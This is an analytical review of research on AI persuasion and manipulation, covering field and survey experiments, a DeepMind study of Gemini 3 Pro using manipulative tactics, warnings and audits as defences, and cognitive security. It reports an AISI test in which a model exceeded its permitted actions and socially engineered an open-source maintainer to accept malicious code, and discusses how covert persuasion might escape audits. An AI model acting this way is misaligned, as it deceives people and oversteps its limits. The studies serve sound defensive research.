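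More survey experiments wouldn't add much either. Once one has found a large effect, the next will probably find one too, whether or not the claim about ordinary use is true. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the same step ten times, which would raise the reader's confidence from 40% to 79%. All ten experiments would have paid participants for their attention, so even together they couldn't show what happens when people aren't paid.

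The answer depends much more on how the reader judges the field experiment. A reader who considers it unrepresentative might think its result had a 40% chance of occurring even if the claim were true, and would end up 31% confident in the claim instead of 10%. Two people can therefore accept the same figures and disagree mainly about how closely the experiment resembled ordinary use.

### The argument from missing effects

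In the November 2026 article on the midterms, Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli reasons that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-persuades experts in studies, so if it worked as well outside them, there should be visible signs. Tadepalli finds none in the midterm results, in covert influence operations or among fake accounts on social media, and concludes that the studies mislead people about real-world impact.

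Missing evidence counts against an effect only to the extent that we would probably have noticed the effect if it existed. The election results could reveal only very large effects, so the lack of evidence counts heavily against claims that AI already controls how people vote, but hardly at all against claims of smaller effects.

An effect can also be missing because few people tried to produce it. Most of the campaign money that Tadepalli describes went on adverts, and only a few campaigns used chatbots to hold conversations with voters. Tadepalli could reasonably reply that campaigns badly want to win and would have used chatbots widely if they worked. But campaigns may be slow to adopt new tools or worry about how voters would react.

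Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is that the studies test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. The evidence for these three points varies:

- **Attention:** The field experiment supports this point, but only as part of the explanation, since hidden persuasion also had much less effect than the open conversation on the people it reached.
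- **Weak beliefs:** The conspiracy experiments recruited believers and still found large effects. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with more extreme views, but this depended on how the team analysed the data.
- **Trust:** Hidden persuasion achieved little even though participants had already used their assistant for a month. Its effect was 0.060 SD among those who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

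Tadepalli's argument covers only AI that communicates information and opinions directly, not AI that controls what a platform recommends. The experiment on X's feed found a measurable effect on political views among people using a real platform. Tadepalli's article is therefore not evidence that AI has no influence on opinion outside studies.

AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Tadepalli also uses these results to consider whether this progress will carry over to "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as parts of AI research. Persuasion is one of the few fuzzy tasks with real-world evidence, so failure there could mean that AI will struggle with others. But much of the failure occurs because the audience can ignore the persuader. An AI that designs experiments doesn't face this problem, so weak results in politics are poor evidence about how well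 it will do research.

### Measuring exposure

Velez and colleagues conclude from the same gap that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is when it does. This would provide what the survey evidence most lacks. Companies could measure much of this exposure with logs they already have, and outside researchers could estimate it from conversations that users agree to share.

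But measuring exposure would not be enough. Multiplying the share of people the slanted assistant reached by the effect of an open conversation gives a predicted average effect of 0.18 SD, more than five times what the team found. In ordinary use, the persuasive content may be a sentence in an answer about something else, so researchers also need to measure the effect of such sentences.

The team argues that survey experiments "likely overstate" the risk to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This reason applies less to voters who ask a chatbot for advice, so survey experiments may be a fairly good guide to how chatbots affect them.

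### Impressions against experiments

Linch agrees with much of Tadepalli's picture of the present. The October 2026 article for Forethought, with moderate uncertainty, gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experimental evidence, which it calls limited.

This seems to reverse the usual ranking of evidence. An impression at least concerns the right setting, though it has no control group and probably misses successful persuasion, since people seldom say that a chatbot gave them an opinion. Linch also defines persuasion far more broadly than the experiments do, so even a rough impression may deserve more weight than the result of a ten-minute chat about pensions.

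An experiment can underestimate what a model is able to do and also overestimate what it does in ordinary use. Linch points out that ethical and practical limits keep researchers from getting the most persuasive behaviour out of a model. For example, they can't let it threaten participants or spend a year winning their trust.

In the December article, Linch gives a more specific reason for doubting that AI persuades at a professional level outside experiments. Industries that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other white-collar industries do. Use is very high in software engineering, where AI can do many tasks at a professional level. If chatbots could sell better than salespeople, firms that depend on sales should be adopting them as readily as software firms do.

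This is better evidence than a general impression, because firms track their sales and lose money if they choose badly. However, Linch offers it as an observation and gives no figures for AI use in either kind of industry. Sales might also lag behind software for other reasons. A programmer can often run AI-written code and see within minutes whether it works, while a sales manager may need months to tell whether a chatbot is losing customers. A firm could find out for its own market by randomly routing customers to an AI or a human and comparing what they buy and return.

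### Whether weak effects today limit later ones

Linch expects AI to become much more persuasive, even though the December article accepts that the experimental results have mostly not affected the real world so far. These views are consistent because the forecast is about later systems, but they leave open how much a weak result today should count against such a forecast.

In the invented example, the reader could replace the claim about ordinary use with one about the future, that chatbots will move their users' opinions by at least 5 points a year by 2035. A tiny effect in 2026 is nearly as likely if this claim is true (say 60%) as if it is false (say 70%), so the field experiment lowers the reader's confidence only from 40% to 36%. The reply that today's weak effects don't limit future systems is therefore correct.

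But the same reasoning weakens the case for the forecast. Anyone who dismisses the field experiment because it tested old models can't also cite the contests with human experts as a sign of what is coming, since those tested old models too. Both give some information about the future, and how much depends on what is likely to change.

The attention problem would shrink if people got much more of their information and advice from AI, but better arguments alone would not remove it. Velez and colleagues expect that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots more in daily life and during elections. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online discussion of more advanced systems, describes an extreme version in which an AI could influence a decision-maker directly and through allies, constituents and social media, and the decision-maker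 might not be able to avoid AI even by trying.

No experiment has tested anything like this, so it is still an extrapolation. It is more useful than a bare prediction of superhuman persuasion because researchers can track the condition it depends on. They could survey a random sample of people each year about how much of their news, advice and correspondence comes through an AI system, and run experiments to test whether hidden persuasion works better on those who rely on AI most.

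### Whether successful manipulation would be visible

Critics of the argument from missing effects can also reply that successful covert persuasion leaves few traces, so investigators may catch only the clumsy attempts.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years of research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In an example from the institute's own testing, a model attempting a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

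As AISI notes, such examples illustrate possible risks but don't show how effective AI is at influencing people. For example, an employer may hire a false applicant because of forged documents or real technical skill. Still, the cases show that looking only at elections would miss some kinds of harm, since someone trying to insert malicious code only needs to persuade one maintainer.

Average effects can be very misleading when an attack needs to deceive only one person. If an AI has a 1% chance of deceiving any given maintainer and approaches 200 of them, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance would be lower if maintainers warned each other, but a success rate too low to matter in an election could still be enough for an attack.

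The claim that successful covert persuasion would be invisible needs limits, because otherwise people could use it to explain away any lack of evidence. Covert persuasion by a widely used chatbot has to appear somewhere in its replies, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and look for answers that become more politicised. A company that pushed a general left-wing or right-wing view would have to change its chatbot's answers on many topics, which would give auditors more chances to notice.

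Users may also notice when an AI is trying to persuade them. Participants in the field study rated the open chat 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a harmless chat. The difference between the slanted and unmodified assistants was 0.13 SD. The open chat was about ten times as persuasive as the slanted assistant, and the difference in these ratings was about twelve times as large. Two comparisons can't establish a general rule, but they give no sign that the slanted assistant was both effective and hard to detect.

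An audit works less well when a company gives its model special instructions for certain users, since auditors would have to create accounts that resemble theirs. Auditors also can't see conversations with an open model that someone runs on their own computer. In both cases, a lack of reported manipulation is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Mistakes in both directions

Leaving out the setting can easily turn a laboratory effect into a claim about society. Clark (2026) reported the contests with debaters and canvassers in *Import AI 462*, an issue of a widely read newsletter, under a heading that said AI can "decisively" out-persuade humans. In the text, Clark called the results "definitive" and described the AI as better at text-based persuasion with real-world consequences.

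Much of this is accurate. The AI clearly won in typed conversations, and Clark limits the claim to text. But the real-world consequence was how strangers divided a £1 bonus the researchers had just given them. Clark also says humans can match the AI if researchers place "artificial constraints" on it, but those constraints only held the AI to human length and speed. A reader who saw only the heading might expect AI to win in a debating hall or a sales meeting, which the contests did not test.

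A small field effect does not prove that AI persuasion is harmless. Velez and colleagues warn that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Their average also combines an estimated effect of 0.057 SD on people who had opposed basic income with one of 0.022 SD on people who had supported it. The difference may be partly because the assistant could slip in arguments for the policy more easily than arguments against it.

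To show that an effect is safely small, researchers have to specify the smallest effect that would be harmful and then rule out effects that large. If that threshold were 0.1 SD, the field experiment would rule it out for this assistant and this issue, because the upper end of its interval is 0.069 SD. If the threshold were instead a shift of 2 percentage points in a referendum on basic income, the experiment would not rule it out, because the interval for that outcome runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. If the best estimate stayed at about 1 point, ruling out a 2-point shift would take roughly 20,000 participants, about eight times as many as completed the final survey.

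## Cognitive security research and what it has contributed

A study may need 20,000 participants, agreed measures and an AI system that people actually use to rule out a small effect. Researchers in cognitive security want to make such studies routine, although their field began by studying warfare and computer attacks rather than persuasion.

### From information warfare to AI safety

In 1994 the analyst Martin Libicki distinguished attacks on a computer's hardware or software from "semantic" attacks, which leave the computer working but mislead the people who rely on it. A team at Dartmouth College studied semantic attacks from 2001 to 2003. Thompson, who was on the team, recounts this research with Guillory in *The history of the semantic hacking project* (2025).

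In one of the team's examples, from 1999, three people bought shares in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, for 5 to 17 cents each. They then posted more than 500 messages on internet forums under various names, claiming that a buyout was close. The price reached $15 within a day, and they made $364,000 without breaking into any computer. The team suggested that comparing writing styles could expose such schemes by showing that hundreds of posts came from a few authors.

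Rand Waltzman, of the research organisation RAND, popularised the term "cognitive security" in testimony to Congress in April 2017. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 115-426*, includes an example from Russia. In 2011, opposition groups used a Twitter hashtag to plan a demonstration, and government supporters flooded the hashtag with about ten junk messages a second. Twitter kept running, but the protesters could no longer find their instructions. Waltzman wanted a field that would protect readers from such floods, as ordinary computer security protects servers.

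People have since defined the term in different ways. *Psychological Information Influence* defines it as a state in which malign influence "is incapable of altering human cognition", a standard nobody could meet. Yin and Heng, in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, focus on protecting how people weigh evidence, as well as the beliefs they end up with. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, extend the term to machines, since false documents planted online can end up in a model's training data. A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal argues for dividing "cognitive warfare" into narrower problems, so that each vulnerability gets its own safeguard.

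Most of these definitions assume an attacker. That suits propaganda and fraud, but a chatbot that flatters its users may mislead them without anyone intending it.

### The case for an AI safety cause

Jacob Steinhardt defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions, which does not require an attacker. In a May 2026 post, *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area*, he argues that this ability will be increasingly at risk as AI improves, and that the damage has already begun.

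The post gives three kinds of evidence. First, leading models had become as persuasive as humans on political issues, and further training made them more so. Second, people developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Third, scammers used deepfaked video to impersonate the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup on a call, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

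These examples differ a lot in what they establish. Experiments support the claim about persuasion, and AI has since beaten expert humans in typed conversation, but the effect in everyday use may be much smaller. The reports of delusions don't establish that chatbots caused the delusions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, a summary of a RAND report, adds that most reported cases involve people with earlier mental health conditions. In the Arup case the cause is clear, but the scammers succeeded through impersonation, not argument. Calling a colleague back on a known number can stop that kind of fraud, but it doesn't protect people from a chatbot that gives slanted answers.

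Steinhardt proposes testing many models cheaply with simulated users, and running large studies of real people to check the simulations and measure long-term effects. Steinhardt also argues that evaluators should be independent of developers, that developers should disclose what their training rewards and how their models behave in long conversations, and that liability should be clearer when AI causes harm.

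Steinhardt also argues that child-safety groups would make strong political allies, and credits them as the main force that blocked a ten-year moratorium on US states' AI laws. An AI that can exploit adults can also exploit children, and protecting either group requires many of the same institutions, such as independent evaluators.

Independent evaluation would serve both causes, but other rules would not. An age limit on companion chatbots, for example, would not help a minister who relies on an AI adviser. The randomised evidence comes almost entirely from adults, partly because experiments on children raise harder ethical questions, so the alliance would have the least experimental evidence about children, the group on which it would be politically strongest.

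### Control and simulated people

One commenter on the post objected that people have never controlled their beliefs and have only some influence over them, because parents, friends and advertising shape them too. The commenter suggested a different standard, that people should know about and consent to any content designed to change their minds.

This test is easier to apply than "control". An openly persuasive chatbot can pass it, but an assistant with secret instructions can't. It doesn't cover sycophancy, though, which can change people's beliefs even if nobody designed it to. Another test is whether people stand by a change once they learn what caused it. In the study of sponsored books, researchers came close to this by revealing the promotion and letting participants reconsider.

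Another objection was that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be a good tool for manipulating them. Steinhardt agreed that the risk was important but expected evaluators to benefit more than large companies. The simulated users would need to be realistic only over short periods, and only enough to make a model behave as it would with real people. A company that wanted to optimise its chatbot for people's short-term reactions could already do so on its own users. Evaluators often have no users, and they need a way to compare models under identical conditions.

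The reply is convincing for large companies, but a propagandist running an open model, like an evaluator, has no users and would gain the same advantage. That advantage could be large, since in the British experiments of 2025 a reward model that predicted changes of mind made a small open model about 50% more persuasive.

A simulator that writes realistic user messages but doesn't predict changes of mind would be safer to share. Evaluators could use it to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people. But to use that figure as a measure of danger, they would need to know that more attempts lead to more influence.

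### A test of manipulation on 10,101 people

Google DeepMind tested this link in people, using its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

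Each study followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance task, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with the AI for at least five turns, and it had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option.
3. For half of the AI group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information.
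4. Participants gave their view again.
5. They then had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money.
6. The researchers explained the deception in a video and text, and participants had to pass a quiz on the explanation.

In the policy task, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the finance task, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a $1 bonus. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask for a consultation or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

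The team counted a belief as "flipped" if someone who started on the other side of the scale's midpoint crossed to the AI's side. For everyone else, they recorded whether the belief became stronger. This makes the results easy to compare across topics but ignores the size of a change. A move from 49 to 51 could count as a flip, while a move from 10 to 49 could not.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
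|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | AI given only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Manipulative version beat the other two |
| Agreed to sign or seek advice | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
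| Committed money | No detectable difference | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference |

The cards were also one-sided, so these comparisons measure what talking with the AI added beyond reading a biased text, and probably understate the AI's total effect. The three subjects are also hard to rank, because the cards were unusually persuasive in the health task, where the researchers presented them as focus group reviews. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be due to its safeguards on medical topics.

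The researchers stress that results from one country may not apply in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. But these tests combined the experimental groups, so the results could reflect a general difference, such as Indian participants being more willing to sign petitions. They don't show that the AI had a different effect in India.

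### Whether manipulative tactics predicted influence

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to check every AI reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics and measure how often the AI used them. The tactics included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other people. They tested this automated judge on 499 replies that people had also labelled.

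The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked it to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. Yet in the policy studies, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs, signed the petition or donated.

Individual tactics showed no clear pattern either. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that used fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the AI cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. No tactic was significantly related to what people did. These are correlations, and the AI may have used fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

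A non-significant difference does not prove that the two versions were equally effective, and manipulation may have helped in some settings. The manipulative version did better on one measure of belief in finance and one in health, but the team had not validated its automated judge on those topics and did not count tactics there.

The AI also used manipulative tactics more often when the team ran the test with simulated participants than with real people. This is a problem for Steinhardt's plan, because an evaluator relying on simulated users might overestimate how often a model manipulates. The human study also shows why the frequency of manipulation alone would be a poor measure of influence.

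### Why ordinary caution may fail

If conspicuous tactics add little, people may be responding to features of a chatbot that don't look like manipulation. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) develops this idea, starting from research on epistemic vigilance, the habit of checking what others tell us for reasons to doubt it. People look for hesitation, self-interest or a lack of knowledge, and tend to accept a claim if they find none of these.

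Among humans, these cues carry information. Someone who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and someone who spends an hour helping a stranger probably cares. A chatbot is fluent whether or not it is right, and it can be patient without effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are real, but they don't imply the knowledge or goodwill they would in a person.

Maynard proposes four ways this could weaken people's caution:

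- Fluent text feels true.
- Warmth and apparent competence create trust, although the chatbot has nothing at stake.
- People ask the chatbot to judge arguments for them, so they stop judging for themselves.
- Training teaches models to agree with users, without the signs of calculation that give away a human flatterer.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested. The paper cites the large British study of 2025 as showing that AI messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. But that study compared AI conversations to messages written by the same models, so the later contests between AI and human experts would be better support.

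The hypothesis predicts that explicit warnings should restore vigilance. It also predicts, in what Maynard labels speculation, that sophisticated users may be easier to influence because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice problems. The limited evidence so far is against this second prediction. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, and PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that a slanted chatbot had slightly less influence on people who said they knew more about AI. Neither result comes from randomly assigning people to gain experience with AI or knowledge of it.

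### Warnings

Warnings are the best-tested defence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), Orchinik and Rand told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, although the interval just includes zero. Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference.

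Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced the shift by a combined 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), which they calculated by averaging the percentage reductions for each topic and style of argument. Their averages in points suggest a smaller benefit. Warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, and people without a warning shifted by 8.42, which implies a reduction of about a quarter. The 8.42 figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34. The warnings clearly helped, but the claim that they halved the shift is less secure than the narrow interval around 48.1% suggests.

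A good defence should protect people from bad arguments without making them reject good ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show how a warning can fail to do this. They instructed GPT-4.1 to be truthful as it tried to correct 2,144 Americans' economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.

Before talking with the AI, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The stronger message reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28% (16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% with no message to 22.1% with the stronger one.

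Transcripts suggest this happened because people who had seen the strong message wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest. Maynard expects a warning to restore this kind of vigilance, but here it helped people keep their misconceptions. Politicians who call chatbots biased may therefore make their supporters less responsive to accurate corrections, whether or not the accusation is fair.

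The bias message slightly reduced general trust in AI (by 0.10 SD), while Orchinik and Rand found no detectable loss of trust from theirs. But trust in AI is different from the ability to tell good arguments from bad. To test directly whether a warning improves that ability, researchers could randomly assign people to an accurate or a deceptive chatbot, with or without a warning, and check whether the warning reduced the deceptive chatbot's influence more than the accurate one's.

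Other warnings, about sycophancy and slanted autocomplete, did not reliably reduce the influence of either, which counts against a simple version of Maynard's prediction. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were.

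Training people is another option. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) tested a three-minute lesson in a small randomised trial and reports a 44% rise in scores for ethical decisions and a 25% rise in accuracy at checking information. These are relative gains, so a 44% rise could mean going from 10 points to 14.4 or from 50 to 72. The trial did not test whether the lesson made a persuasive chatbot less effective. The trial only weakly supports the paper's proposal that developers replace their usual disclaimers with its slogan.

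### Outside audits

Auditing a chatbot's answers for political slant does not require users to stay alert, but it has much less experimental support than warnings do. Rickli and Knappe recommend that organisations audit the AI systems they use, though they give no figures on how well this works.

The slanted assistant in the eight-week field experiment mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). An ordinary assistant sometimes raises the subject too, so a single mention would not show that an assistant was slanted, and the auditor would need an earlier or unmodified version for comparison.

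Detecting a small slant takes more questions. Suppose a neutral model favours one side in 50% of its answers, and a slanted one does so in 55%. An auditor would need about 1,560 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them is much easier than recruiting thousands of people for eight weeks. But an audit measures what a chatbot writes, and the DeepMind study gives good reason not to assume that a chatbot's answers predict how much people change. An audit also protects users only if someone acts on the result.

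### What the debate has gained

Cognitive security research has helped both sides of the debate state their disagreements more precisely. Yin and Heng, who direct a task force at Stanford University, propose measuring, roughly, whether people change their minds (conversion), how long the change lasts (persistence), how much they rely on the AI (dependence) and where an idea came from (provenance). Most experiments measure only conversion. The claim that AI threatens people's control over their beliefs is easier to test if its proponents specify which of the four measures should change and by how much.

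Gemini still used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies when given honest instructions, which suggests that such instructions don't make a chatbot harmless. In the health task, the AI often did no better than a few cards, which is evidence against the view that AI can manipulate people at will. Fewer appeals to fear are also not enough to show that a developer has made a model less influential.

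The field also gives governments reasons to act that don't depend on forecasts of superhuman persuasion. Arup lost its money to existing technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity* describes a young user who confides in a companion chatbot that validates her beliefs. Because the chatbot isn't presented as a medical tool, the rules for medical tools don't apply to it. A government could close that gap without knowing how persuasive AI will be in 2030, although it would still need evidence that its new rules help.

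### What limits the research

Human studies are slow. Orchinik and Rand published in September 2026, but their first experiment used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Simulated users could shorten the delay, but researchers would still have to check them against real people whenever models or people's habits changed.

Ethics limits what researchers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Researchers can't deliberately cause such harm, so Akbulut's team used fictitious products and small bonuses. Their experiments can inform a judgement about serious harm but can't test for it directly. Deceiving people without their consent is not an acceptable way around this limit, as the reaction to the covert Reddit experiment showed.

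Most studies are also short. The DeepMind team and both teams that tested warnings about political persuasion measured beliefs straight after the conversation. These experiments don't show whether a warning still works the fiftieth time someone sees it. To study longer effects, researchers could pay a random group to stop using chatbots for a few weeks, as economists did with Facebook users in 2018. That will become harder as people come to depend on AI for work, because fewer will agree to give it up.

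Finally, outsiders need data that companies hold. In the DeepMind study, the company evaluated its own model, with approval from an internal ethics board chaired by independent academics. If users donated their chat records, outsiders could compare companies. But the donors would not be a random sample, and people who had confided the most in a chatbot might be the least willing to share.
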